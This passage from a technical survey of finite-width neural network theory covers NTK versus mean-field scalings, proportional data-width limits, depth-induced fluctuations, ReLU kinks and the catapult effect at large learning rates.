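| Limit | s | Depth | ρ | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | at least 0, below 1 | fixed | goes to 0 | Linear, without feature learning |
| Neural tangent scaling with growing depth | 0 | proportional to n | fixed | Perturbation theory works if ρ is small, and random differences between networks remain |
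| Intermediate | between 0 and 1 | proportional to n^(1−s) | fixed | Perturbation theory works if ρ is small, and effects of order L/n vanish |
| Mean-field or μP | 1 | fixed | of order one | The expansion in NTK differentials has no valid cutoff |

The intermediate limit had not appeared in the literature. With s = ½, n = 10,000 and L = 30, ρ is 0.3 and L/n is 0.003, so feature learning is a hundred times larger than the effects that scale as L/n. A calculation like that of Roberts and Yaida could still describe such a network because ρ is small.

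This weakens the claim that only the mean-field limit can describe feature learning. At fixed depth, μP is the only member of the family that keeps learning features at infinite width, but the other members do too if depth grows at the right rate. However, μP networks of fixed depth can also have the advantage that small ρ gives deep networks, because the richness γ provides the same continuous control. Their training is also close to linear when γ is small.

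Yaida did not claim that any value of s was best and noted in 2022 that nobody had compared the scalings systematically across tasks and architectures. The orders of magnitude for deep networks come from earlier calculations with neural tangent scaling. For networks with one hidden layer, Yaida showed that each higher differential of the NTK brings a higher power of ρ. After the first version of the paper appeared, Yang pointed out that the family of scalings was equivalent to the "uniform parametrization" described in an appendix of his paper with Hu.

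### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has extended the mean-field limit to very deep networks, to weight matrices and to networks that learn one task after another. In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) study residual networks, in which each layer adds a small update to its input. They multiply each update by 1/√L, which keeps signals stable as the depth L grows.

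Their proof deals with the reuse of weights in backpropagation, which complicates the DMFT equations for deep networks. This reuse correlates activations with gradients. Before training, the correlation vanishes as 1/n as the width n grows, but training creates a new correlation that remains at infinite width. In these residual networks, each layer contributes only about 1/L² to the new correlation, compared with 1/L for the main learned change, so the total over the L layers vanishes as L grows. Under some technical assumptions, the trained network converges to a limit in which the forward and backward weights are independent. On CIFAR-10, the measured error fell roughly as 1/L + 1/n, both before training and after 30 passes through the data. The theorem covers residual blocks with a single layer, which are simpler than those in most practical networks.

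*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) applies DMFT to networks trained on one task and then another. In a two-layer linear network with ample data for the first task, training strengthens the hidden kernel along the target direction by √(1 + γ²) − 1, with the same square root as in the example above. Reusing this kernel helps with any second task whose target overlaps with the first. With little data for the first task, the network can learn features from noise, and reusing them can make the second task harder.

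*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) calculates how training changes the singular values of the hidden weight matrices. In a random matrix, the singular values fill a continuous band. Training can push a few out of it, and the theory predicts when each one leaves. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the band stayed in place and the values outside it followed nearly the same path at widths 256 and 2,048. This suggests that the infinite-width limit can describe the learned part of the weights at practical widths.

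It worked less well in ImageNet classifiers and GPT language models, which have many outputs, because training changed the whole band. The infinite-width calculation also holds the input dimension, the batch size and the number of training steps fixed while the width n grows. Lauditi and colleagues think it overestimates performance when the total amount of data is large compared with the model. For linear networks, they let width, input dimension and number of examples grow together.

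## Limits in which data, input dimension or depth grow with width

Both kinds of expansion hold the number of training examples P, the input dimension D (n₀ in the first section) and the depth L fixed while the width n grows. Practical networks often have more training examples than neurons per layer, and the leading correction fails once P is comparable to n. A third approach is therefore to let P, D or L grow in proportion to n and solve the problem separately for each ratio. The answer can differ from the usual infinite-width limit because it depends on which quantity goes to infinity first, as Hanin and Zlokapa (2022) stress in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*.

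Some researchers have used such proportional limits to calculate the distribution of networks after noisy training has reached equilibrium. Others have used them to follow training step by step from random initial weights. The equilibrium problem is simpler because the equilibrium distribution does not depend on the path of training.

### Why a ratio survives

Consider n linear neurons and P orthogonal training inputs, scaled so that each neuron's preactivations on these inputs form a vector hᵢ of P independent standard normal numbers. The hidden layer's kernel is

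$$\hat K=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_ih_i^\top .$$

The average of this matrix is the identity I. As in the previous section, errors of about 1/√n in the individual entries can add up to much larger errors in the eigenvalues. With P examples and n neurons, a typical eigenvalue is off by √((P + 1)/n). For 10,000 neurons, this is 3% with ten examples and 100% with 10,000.

Fitting the training data requires the inverse of the kernel, whose average is exactly

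$$\mathbb E[\hat K^{-1}]=\frac{n}{n-P-1}\,I\qquad\text{for } n>P+1.$$

In the proportional limit, this is 1/(1 − P/n), which equals 2 when n = 2P. An expansion in 1/n at fixed P begins 1 + (P + 1)/n, and for large networks with n = 2P these first terms give about 1.5. Widening the network does not reduce this error if P grows in proportion, because the higher terms, which the proportional limit includes, are powers of P/n.

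The limit is still solvable because the overall distribution of a large random matrix's eigenvalues is predictable. As P and n grow, the histogram of the eigenvalues of K̂ approaches a fixed curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which depends only on P/n. Averages over all the eigenvalues therefore approach the same values for every random initialization.

### One hidden linear layer at equilibrium

Langevin training is gradient descent with weight decay and random noise added at every step. After long enough training, the weights follow a fixed distribution. The probability of a set of weights is proportional to its probability under a Gaussian prior times e^(−loss/T), where T measures the noise. This is also the Bayesian posterior. As T goes to zero, only networks that fit the training data exactly remain.

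Suppose the network is f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ(x) with hᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x/√D, and the prior for every weight is a standard normal distribution. If we fix the output weights aᵢ, the outputs on the P training inputs are sums of Gaussian variables. They are therefore Gaussian, with covariance QK, where

$$K_{\alpha\beta}=\frac{x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta}{D},\qquad Q=\frac1n\sum_i a_i^2 .$$

The output weights enter only through the single number Q. Before training, its probability density is proportional to Q^(n/2−1) e^(−nQ/2), which peaks close to one for large n. Given Q, the probability density for the outputs to equal the targets y is proportional to

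$$Q^{-P/2}\,e^{-Pr/(2Q)},\qquad r=\frac1P\,y^\top K^{-1}y .$$

The number r compares the targets with the outputs of random networks. It is about one for targets that a wide random network would typically produce, and it is four if we double them. Multiplying the two densities gives the distribution of Q after training, whose logarithm is, for large n,

$$\frac n2\Big[\Big(1-\frac Pn\Big)\ln Q-Q-\frac Pn\,\frac rQ\Big].$$

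The factor n in front makes the distribution very narrow, so Q takes the value at which the bracket is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1-Q=\frac Pn\Big(1-\frac rQ\Big).$$

In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) derived a form of this equation that also covers deeper networks and other weight variances. The derivation above follows the *Lecture notes* of Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), who identify Q with the squared length of the output weights.

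The equation is quadratic in Q. Its solution moves from 1 to r as P/n increases. The table compares this solution with the first-order formula for r = 4.

| P/n | Q in the proportional limit | First order, 1 + (P/n)(r − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.029 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 31 |

Higher orders help only at small ratios, since for r = 4 the series in P/n diverges above about 0.07.

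### What changes in the trained network

For a new input x, let k be the vector of its kernel values with the training inputs. The trained networks' predictions at x have mean kᵀK⁻¹y and variance Q(K(x,x) − kᵀK⁻¹k). Because Q cancels in the mean, finite width changes the variance of the predictions but not their mean.

The hidden layer nevertheless learns features. Fitting the data fixes the part of the hidden preactivations that lies along the vector of output weights, and leaves the rest random. The average hidden kernel is therefore

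$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)K+\frac{y\,y^\top}{nQ}.$$

With orthogonal inputs (K = I), r = 4 and P = n, the kernel along the target direction rises from 1 to 3. The kernel between new and training inputs changes to match, so the average prediction stays the same.

With noise, Q also affects the average prediction. Writing A = QK + T·I, the average becomes QkᵀA⁻¹y, so a larger Q has the same effect as less noise. The equation for Q is then

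$$n\Big(1-\frac1Q\Big)=y^\top A^{-1}KA^{-1}y-\operatorname{tr}(KA^{-1}).$$

The version printed by Helias and colleagues lacks a factor of ½ on the trace. They warn that treating Q as a fixed number ignores its fluctuations, which noticeably change the predicted statistics in some settings.

A network with H hidden layers (H = L − 1) has one such factor per layer. All H factors have the same prior and satisfy the same equation, so they take a common value u:

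$$1-u=\frac Pn\Big(1-\frac r{u^H}\Big).$$

The variance of the predictions is multiplied by u^H. Li and Sompolinsky derive this by averaging over the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output, a method they call back-propagating kernel renormalization.

Their theory shows that networks with fewer neurons than examples (n < P) behave qualitatively differently from networks with more. In the infinite-width theory, the test error grows without limit as the prior variance of the weights increases, but for n < P it levels off. A hidden layer with fewer neurons than examples generally cannot fit the data by adjusting the output weights alone, so the data also constrain the hidden weights.

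Li and Sompolinsky compared their formulas with simulated networks of different widths and depths, using random input patterns and noisy linear targets. Their calculation requires no assumptions about the input distribution, but it requires linear neurons and, for exact fitting, fewer examples than input dimensions. A heuristic version also predicted much of the behavior of ReLU networks of modest depth, provided they were not too narrow.

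Whether real training reaches equilibrium is less certain, as Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*. Weights may drift slowly among the many solutions with almost zero loss, but network outputs usually settle about as fast as the loss does. Several groups found that equilibrium theories accurately predict networks trained for a reasonable time with a small learning rate and all the data at each step. The equilibrium distribution cannot describe early stopping or the optimizer's effect on the final prediction.

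### Depth multiplied by data

Hanin and Zlokapa solved the noiseless equilibrium problem for linear networks with one output without taking any limit. Their formulas hold for every training set, depth and choice of widths. They contain Meijer G-functions, a broad family of special functions, which reduce to Bessel functions when the network has one hidden layer. Expanding the formulas for large arguments gives the proportional limits, including limits in which the depth grows.

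Suppose the width is much larger than both P and H, while the product λ = HP/n stays fixed. Each factor u is then close to one, but there are many of them. Writing u = 1 + λt/H turns u^H into e^(λt), and the equation above becomes

$$(1+t)\,e^{\lambda t}=r .$$

For 10,000 neurons per layer, 100 training examples and r = 4, the variance of the predictions is 1.03 times its infinite-width value with one hidden layer and 2.2 times that value with 100 hidden layers. In the deeper network P/n and H/n are both only 0.01, so the error of more than a factor of two in the infinite-width variance is not apparent from either ratio alone.

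As λ grows, the factor approaches r. Hanin and Zlokapa show that this limit is optimal in a Bayesian sense. A very deep network with its prior variance fixed at one makes the same predictions as a shallow network whose prior variance is tuned to make the training targets as probable as possible. Hanin and Zlokapa present this as a principled reason to prefer deep networks.

However, the benefit is limited to one number, the size of the predictions in directions that the training inputs do not cover. At every depth, the average prediction equals that of the linear function that fits the data with the smallest weights.

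### Rescaling and reshaping the kernel of nonlinear networks

In nonlinear networks, training can change the relative size of different parts of the kernel in ways that a single factor does not describe. Helias and colleagues start from the hidden layer's P-by-P kernel matrix C. After averaging over the output weights, they find that the probability of C given the targets is proportional to

$$\exp\Big[-\tfrac12y^\top(C+T)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\ln\det(C+T)-\Gamma(C)\Big],$$

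where T multiplies the identity matrix. The function Γ(C) is proportional to n and measures how unlikely the kernel C is in an untrained network. If P is fixed and n goes to infinity, Γ dominates and the kernel ignores the targets. If P grows with n, all three terms matter.

Kernel-scaling theories summarize the effect of training in one overall factor, as in the linear case. Kernel-adaptation theories solve for the most probable matrix C, which can change by different amounts in different directions. They can therefore describe a hidden layer that becomes more sensitive to patterns related to the targets.

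The extra flexibility reduces accuracy. The factor Q is one number, so its fluctuations vanish as n grows. The matrix C has about P²/2 independent entries, and their fluctuations matter when P is comparable to n. For example, in the linear network with K = I, P = n and r = 4, maximizing over C gives a kernel of 2.56 along the target direction, while the exact average is 3.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) used a related approximation in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*. They replace the interactions among the neurons of a two-layer network with their average effect, so each neuron is an independent draw from the same distribution. That distribution depends on the data and must reproduce the assumed average effect. At finite width, the theory has a phase transition at a critical number of examples. Below this number the weights keep their prior distribution, and above it they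 suddenly align with the target.

The test task was sparse parity, in which the label is the product of a few of the input's ±1 coordinates. For ReLU networks with 512 neurons, the theory roughly predicted where learning begins but greatly underestimated how fast the test error fell afterward. Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback effect in which neurons that start slightly better aligned with the relevant coordinates receive larger updates, while the rest stay near their starting values. Giving each input coordinate its own adjustable prior variance made the theory match the measured learning curves quantitatively.

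### One step of training

The effect of fixed ratios on training is already visible after one step. Consider a two-layer linear network with mean-field scaling, f(x) = (1/γn) a·Wx, and write β for the vector of weights that it applies to the input, so that f(x) = β·x. The inputs have D independent standard normal entries, and the targets are β*·x with |β*| = 1. Let |a|² = n, and subtract the random starting output. The first step of gradient descent changes β by

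$$\eta\,(M+I)\,S\,\beta^*,\qquad M=\frac{W^\top W}{n},\qquad S=\frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^P x_\mu x_\mu^\top .$$

M contains the randomness of the initial weights, and S contains the randomness of the training set. Both have the identity matrix as their average, but the averages of their squares are larger by about D/n and D/P. The average squared error on new inputs after the step is therefore

$$1-4\eta+\eta^2\Big(4+\frac Dn\Big)\Big(1+\frac DP\Big).$$

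With η = ¼, the error is 0.25 for unlimited width and data, but 0.625 for n = P = D, however large all three are. The product also contains a term proportional to D²/(nP), which neither a width correction nor a data correction would give by itself.

Later steps are harder to calculate because by then the errors depend on the same random matrices that will act on them. An adequate theory has to account for how a disturbance at one step affects every later step.

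### Deep linear networks throughout training

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) do this calculation for linear networks of any depth in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*. They let P, D and n grow at fixed ratios while the number of training steps stays fixed. They also treat online training, where each step uses a new batch of B examples and B/D stays fixed.

The equations for a nonlinear network need separate hidden signals for every example, but in a linear network one can average the inputs, weighted by the current errors, and send this single vector through the layers. Each training step therefore adds only one forward and one backward vector per layer, whatever the number of examples. Dynamical mean-field theory then gives equations for how these vectors correlate across steps and how they respond to earlier disturbances.

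The solution splits the test loss into three parts:

- the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many networks trained on different random datasets,
- the variance due to limited width, with a prefactor of D/(γ²n),
- the variance due to limited data, with a prefactor of D/P.

The remaining error after averaging also depends on D/n and D/P, so averaging many narrow networks does not reproduce an infinitely wide one. The mean shift in the 1/n expansion already implied this, but here the result holds when D/n and D/P are not small.

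In simulations and theory for networks with four hidden layers, wider networks learned faster under mean-field scaling, and the best learning rate hardly changed with width. Under neural tangent scaling, wider networks could learn more slowly, and the best learning rate increased with width. When training reused the same examples, the test error could fall and then rise. With new examples at every step, it fell steadily as width and batch size increased.

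Bordelon and Pehlevan also studied inputs whose variances fall as a power law, for which their theory is approximate. A lazy network's loss falls as t^(−b), where a smaller b means a harder task. In a very wide network that learns features, the loss falls as t^(−2b/(1+b)) if b is below one. For b = 0.5, the exponent improves from 0.5 to 0.67. Feature learning does not improve the exponent for easier tasks. The formula was reasonably accurate from widths and batch sizes of about 16, but narrow networks eventually learned more slowly than it predicts.

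These results account for depth, feature learning and limited data together, which the 1/n expansions cannot do when P is comparable to n. However, they apply only to networks that represent linear functions, and they assume random Gaussian inputs and targets generated by a linear rule plus noise.

### When learned directions stand out from the noise

Lauditi and colleagues use the same limit to track the singular values of the weight matrices. A square random matrix whose entries have variance 1/n has singular values between 0 and 2. Adding an independent rank-one matrix of strength s leaves the largest singular value at 2 if s is at most 1, so the added direction doesn't show up in the singular values. If s is larger, one singular value moves out to s + 1/s, for example to 2.5 for s = 2.

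The weight changes made by training depend on the initial weights, because the signals used to compute them pass through those weights. Lauditi and colleagues therefore first solve the training equations for the correlations and responses, then insert these into a condition that determines which singular values have left the random band at each step.

Online training for t steps uses Bt examples. The infinite-width theory treats Bt/n and D/n as zero, whereas the proportional theory for linear networks keeps both ratios. The proportional theory also predicts how the largest eigenvalue of the NTK grows toward the edge of stability. This growth depends strongly on n/D under neural tangent scaling but very little under mean-field scaling, which explains why a learning rate tuned on a small network works on a large one only under mean-field scaling.

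For networks whose number of outputs grows with the width, Lauditi and colleagues solved only one step of gradient descent.

### Nonlinear networks that learn from a teacher

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) extended the proportional approach to nonlinear training in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*. A two-layer "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network of the same width n, and n/D stays fixed. Each step uses one new Gaussian input and a small learning rate, and the output weights are all equal and do not train.

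The important quantities are the overlaps Ωᵢⱼ, the dot products between the weight vectors of neurons i and j divided by D. For narrow networks, one can write equations for every overlap. Here there are about n² of them, so Zhou and colleagues follow their distribution through the sums

$$Q_\ell=\frac1n\sum_{i,j}\Omega_{ij}^{\,\ell}.$$

There are three such sums for each ℓ, one each for teacher–teacher, teacher–student and student–student overlaps. The test loss is exactly

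$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\Big(Q_\ell^{\text{teacher}}-2Q_\ell^{\text{mixed}}+Q_\ell^{\text{student}}\Big),$$

where μ_ℓ is the strength of the degree-ℓ part of the nonlinearity, in an expansion in Hermite polynomials.

Early in training, the overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron is about 1/√D. Because there are n² overlaps, their squares still give a Q₂ of order one, but their cubes add up to about 1/√D or less, which vanishes as D grows. So the student can learn the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher while no student neuron resembles any teacher neuron. If the overlaps follow a Gaussian distribution, Q₁ and Q₂ obey closed equations. Simulations with 400 neurons and 100 input dimensions agreed closely with these equations until the loss reached a plateau.

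Learning the linear part of the target takes a number of examples proportional to D, and learning the quadratic part takes a number proportional to D². Kernel methods can learn the same quadratic approximation with about D² examples. In this model, a nonlinear network trained on a dataset proportional to its width therefore learns only the linear part of its target. The earlier theories' restriction to linear networks matters less for such data, but networks go beyond kernel methods only with much larger datasets.

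That step is specialization, in which individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons. Let p be the lowest degree above two that the nonlinearity contains, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. An overlap ω then grows at a rate proportional to ω^(p−1). The largest overlaps start at about √(ln n / n), so reaching order one takes about

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,\frac{n^{1+p/2}}{(\ln n)^{(p-2)/2}}$$

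examples. For ReLU this is n³/ln n at a fixed learning rate, whereas the network has only about n² weights. A 1/n expansion at fixed data and input dimension cannot describe this transition.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the measured times followed the formula for networks of up to 560 neurons and input dimensions. A cruder estimate of the gradient noise had suggested that much smaller learning rates would be needed. Zhou and colleagues explain that the student keeps correcting its linear and quadratic parts, which filters out much of the noise. Their calculation assumes that this correction is perfect, which simulations support.

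No small set of equations describes the transition. When the simulations started with every student neuron already slightly aligned with its own teacher neuron, five quantities were enough to reproduce the rest of training, but such a start skips the transition. Zhou and colleagues can again calculate where the aligned neurons end up after specialization. ReLU students often get stuck with some neurons pointing exactly opposite to their teacher neurons, and the output weights cannot correct this error because they are fixed.

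## What sets the size of the corrections, and when the expansion fails

The kernel expansion of the two-layer linear network requires the width n to be large compared with the squared target y², and the mean-field expansion requires n to be large compared with the number of training examples P. Width also has to exceed depth, because small random errors in one layer carry over into the next, and in a deep network they build up until the infinite-width theory no longer describes it.

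### How errors build up with depth

A linear network shows this without approximation. Suppose it has L − 1 hidden layers of n neurons, standard normal weights and an input with |x|² = n₀. Let q_ℓ be the average squared preactivation in layer ℓ. Given q_ℓ, the n preactivations of the next layer are independent Gaussian variables with variance q_ℓ, so

$$q_{\ell+1}=q_\ell\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2,$$

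where the gᵢ are new standard normal numbers. The factor that multiplies q_ℓ has mean 1 and variance 2/n, so its mean square is 1 + 2/n. The network's output is Gaussian with variance q = q_{L−1}, which is a product of L − 1 independent factors. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[q]=1,\qquad \mathbb E[q^2]=\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{L-1}\approx e^{2L/n}.$$

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* derives the same power of 1 + 2/n from a recursion for the fourth moment of the preactivations. The output variance q is 1 for every infinitely wide network, but at finite width it differs between networks, with a relative variance of about 2L/n when 2L/n is small.

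| L/n | Variance of q | First-order formula, 2L/n | Median of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 2 | 0.37 |

The median falls because the factors multiply. The logarithm of q takes one random step per layer, with mean −1/n and variance 2/n, so after L layers it is roughly Gaussian with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n. At L/n = 1, about three quarters of the networks have q below its average, which stays at 1 because a few networks have very large outputs. The average over initializations is then a poor guide to any one network. Roberts and Yaida call such networks overly deep and expect them to be useless in practice, because even at critical initialization signals grow very large in some of them and shrink toward zero in others.

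### ReLU networks and the phase of initialization

ReLU networks fluctuate more. At the critical weight variance C_W = 2, the recursion for the tensor V adds 5K² at each layer, so each layer's factor has variance 5/n instead of 2/n, and e^(2L/n) becomes e^(5L/n).

Hanin and Nica proved that, for a network with L hidden layers of width n and a single input x, the NTK ratio E[Θ(x,x)²]/E[Θ(x,x)]² lies between two universal constants times e^(5L/n). If the hidden layers have different widths, the sum of 1/n_ℓ over the layers replaces L/n, so the narrowest layers contribute most. For example, nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one of 10 give a sum of 0.109, the same as 109 layers of 1,000 neurons.

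Hanin and Nica also bounded the average change of the kernel in the first step of gradient descent on a single input. For inputs with entries of order one, the relative change is of order ηL²/n times e^(5L/n), where η is the learning rate. The average kernel grows in proportion to L, so a stable learning rate must shrink as 1/L, and the change per step is then of order L/n. The target has no effect on this average, because changing the sign of the output weights reverses the target's contribution. The result therefore shows that the kernel changes, but not that the change is useful. They conjectured that networks with small but nonzero L/n are stable enough to train and can still learn features.

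Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, computed the exact ratio E[Θ²]/E[Θ]² when depth and width go to infinity together. This ratio gives the size of the fluctuations, which bounds with unspecified constants do not. They considered three phases, set by the weight variance C_W. In the ordered phase (C_W below 2 for ReLU), gradients shrink from layer to layer, and in the chaotic phase (C_W above 2) they grow. The critical value between the two is called the edge of chaos. The table gives the ratio from their formulas, with the input dimension equal to the width at criticality. A value of 1 means that every network has the same kernel.

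| L/n | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 23 | 56 |

At L/n = 0.1, the kernel of a critical network typically differs from its average by about half of that average. At L/n = 1, e^(5L/n) is 148, more than six times the exact ratio. Simulations at widths of 100, 200 and 500, with 500 initializations each, agreed with the formulas.

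In the ordered phase, the kernel is stable but contains almost no information about the inputs. It is the same for every network, however deep, and its relative change in the first step of gradient descent on one example goes to zero, whereas in the chaotic phase that change goes to infinity at a fixed learning rate. The part of the ordered-phase kernel that comes from the weights has a factor of (C_W/2)^(L−1), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for C_W = 1 and 20 layers. The rest comes from the biases of the last few layers. Seleznova and Kutyniok found that as depth increases, the kernel between two different inputs quickly approaches the kernel of an input with itself. A kernel matrix whose entries are all nearly equal has one large eigenvalue, and the rest are close to zero, so the network can quickly learn little more than a constant.

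The one-step result also did not carry over to full training. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST with Adam, starting in each of the three phases. During training, the kernel between images of the same digit became larger than the kernel between images of different digits, and the kernel changed noticeably even in the ordered phase.

### How accurate is the first correction?

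*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* puts the error that remains after including the correction of order L/n at order L²/n². For a network with depth L = 10 and width n = 100, this gives an estimated error of 1%, assuming the omitted terms have a coefficient of one.

The coefficient affects how accurate the first-order formula is. For the mean square of the output variance, E[q²], the formula gives 1.18 in the linear network and the exact value is 1.195, so the error is between 1% and 2%. In the ReLU network, the formula gives 1.45 and the exact value is 1.55. The omitted terms therefore add 0.10, ten times the estimate of 0.01. A ten-layer ReLU network needs about 300 neurons per layer to reduce them to 0.01.

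Higher cumulants have even larger coefficients. The first one the truncated theory omits involves six preactivations. For ReLU, the textbook's formula for it is 75L²/n² in units of K³, where K is the average variance of a preactivation. This equals 0.75 at L = 10 and n = 100.

These numbers describe untrained networks, and L/n alone does not determine the error after training.

### An optimal ratio of depth to width

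If small L/n leaves too little feature learning and large L/n leaves too much randomness, some ratio in between should be best. The order-L/n formula for the trained network cannot be used to find it, because a prediction error linear in L/n has no minimum at an intermediate value. Roberts and Yaida instead use a criterion that requires no training: they choose the ratio that maximizes the mutual information between two halves of the neurons in the last layer, which measures how much the values in one half reveal about the values in the other.

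In an infinitely wide network this information is zero, because the outputs are independent. At finite width the outputs depend on each other through the random variance q that they share. Write κ = νL/n for the relative variance of q, where ν depends on the nonlinearity. For one input and m outputs, the information is

$$\frac{m^2\kappa^2}{32}\Big[1-\frac{(20+3m)\,\kappa}{6}\Big]$$

up to order 1/n³. It is largest at κ = 4/(20 + 3m), so the optimal ratio is

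$$r^*=\frac{4}{(20+3m)\,\nu}.$$

| Nonlinearity | ν | r* for 2 outputs | r* for 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 2/3 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| none (linear) | 2 | 0.077 | 0.04 |
| ReLU | 5 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

With 1,000 neurons per layer and two outputs, the optimal depth is about 230 layers for tanh, 77 for a linear network and 31 for ReLU.

Roberts and Yaida present this as a heuristic, and the maximum is doubtful. At r*, the negative term in the bracket is already two thirds of the positive one, so the omitted terms cannot be small. In a linear network, the exact information has no upper limit as L/n grows. The ratio of two outputs has the same distribution at every depth, but the spread of their common size keeps widening, so one output gives more and more information about the size of the other. The maximum therefore comes from cutting off the series. The values of r* are more useful as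 a guide to where the expansion in L/n becomes unreliable, which happens in ReLU networks at about a seventh of the depth of tanh networks of the same width.

Residual connections move the limit to greater depths. Suppose each layer passes on γ times its input and adds a new ReLU contribution, with the weight variance chosen so that the signal keeps its size. The same calculation as before gives

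$$\nu=(1-\gamma^2)(5-\gamma^2).$$

For γ² = 0.9, ν falls from 5 to 0.41, and r* for two outputs rises from 0.031 to 0.38. If the new contribution shrinks with depth, so that γ² = 1 − 1/L, the relative variance of q stays at about 4/n for any large L. This fits the experiments of Yao and colleagues on residual networks with a similar scaling, where the error was roughly 1/L + 1/n, with no term that grew with L/n.

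### Where ReLU breaks the expansion

The expansion in 1/n begins with a Taylor series in the learning rate, and the kink in ReLU can make that series wrong. For example, if a ReLU neuron's preactivation is 0.1 and a training step lowers it by 0.3, the neuron switches off and its output is 0. The Taylor series around the starting point gives −0.2. Higher-order terms do not correct this, because the second and all higher derivatives are zero at 0.1.

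In a wide network each preactivation moves by only about 1/√n, so few neurons cross the kink. Their combined effect on the kernel can still exceed the corrections in the expansion. Take one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with neural tangent scaling, one training input of length one and a target y, and subtract the starting output. The infinite-width kernel is Θ = 1. During training, the preactivation of an active neuron with output weight aᵢ changes by about aᵢy/√n. For positive y, the neurons that switch off are those with negative aᵢ and a small positive preactivation, and they make up a fraction of about y/(2π√n). A neuron that is off on the only training input receives no gradient, so none switches back on. When a neuron switches off, the kernel loses its term aᵢ²/n, and the total change is

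$$\Delta\Theta\approx-\frac{y}{\pi\sqrt n}.$$

If no neuron crossed the kink, the kernel would rise by about 2y²/n, which is 0.0002 for n = 10,000 and y = 1. In fact, about 16 neurons switch off and the kernel falls by 0.0032. This fall is of order 1/√n, and a series in whole powers of 1/n cannot contain such a term, so computing more orders would not correct the prediction.

With many training examples, neurons also switch on, which cancels much of the effect. This may be why Lee and colleagues found that the change in the kernel of their ReLU networks scaled closer to 1/n when they trained on 128 images.

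In ReLU networks before training, the average of Θ(x,x) has no finite-width correction. Guillen and colleagues proved this for every nonlinearity that satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for positive c. It holds because the average of σ² over a Gaussian preactivation is proportional to the preactivation's variance, and the average of σ′² does not depend on that variance. Random differences in the variance therefore cancel when one averages over networks. For two different inputs, the kernel also depends nonlinearly on the angle between their hidden-layer signals, so random fluctuations in the angle shift the average kernel. In sampled ReLU networks, Guillen and colleagues found no shift for equal inputs, and for different inputs they found a shift that disappeared only as n grew.

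The two facts are consistent because one concerns an average over untrained networks and the other a change during training. Even when the average is exact, the kernel of a single network fluctuates by the amounts in the earlier table.

Roberts and Yaida note that their recursions cover GELU and SWISH, two smooth functions that resemble ReLU. For these functions, the Taylor series is valid as long as a preactivation moves by much less than the width of the rounded corner. That width is of order one for GELU, so n only has to be large compared with y². A smooth function with a much sharper corner would need a correspondingly wider network for the expansion to apply.

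### Large learning rates

The expansion also fails when the learning rate η is large. In the formula for a network trained on one example, the coefficient Z_A contains a factor of 1/(2 − ηλ), where λ is the kernel value. The correction therefore grows without bound as ηλ approaches the stability limit of 2. Beyond that point, the output in the kernel limit oscillates with ever-increasing amplitude.

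A finite network can recover. With a target of zero, the one-step equations of the two-layer linear network become

$$f_{t+1}=f_t\Big(1-\eta\Theta_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{n}\Big),\qquad \Theta_{t+1}=\Theta_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}\,(\eta\Theta_t-4).$$

With Θ = 2 and η = 1.5, the output at first doubles in size and changes sign at every step, while the kernel hardly moves because f²/n is tiny. Once f² is comparable to n, the kernel update in the second equation becomes large. Its factor ηΘ − 4 is negative, so the kernel falls quickly until ηΘ is below 2, and then the output shrinks to zero.

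| Width n | Learning rate | Largest output, starting from 1 | Final kernel, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.9998 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 57, after 7 steps | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 607, after 10 steps | 0.12 |

Using a hundred times more neurons delays the collapse by three steps but does not make it smaller. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues described this behavior in 2020 and called it the catapult mechanism, because the loss first shoots up and training then lands in a region where the kernel is smaller. In this model it occurs for learning rates between 2/Θ and 4/Θ, and training diverges above 4/Θ. The researchers saw the same pattern in deep networks on real data and often found the best test performance at learning rates in the catapult range.

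The theorems about the kernel limit remain true, because they assume either a fixed number of steps as n grows or a learning rate below the threshold. Here the relevant number of steps grows as the logarithm of n, because a term of relative size 1/n that quadruples at every step reaches order one after about ½ log₂ n steps.

Later work kept the second-order terms in the parameters but did not expand further in 1/n. Zhu, Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that such quadratic models also go through a catapult phase, which models linear in their parameters cannot. The two-layer linear network is itself a quadratic model, since its output is a product of two sets of weights. The expansion therefore fails because it treats the kernel's movement as small, and a theory with only second derivatives can describe the catapult phase if one solves its equations in full.

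### Networks that reuse their weights

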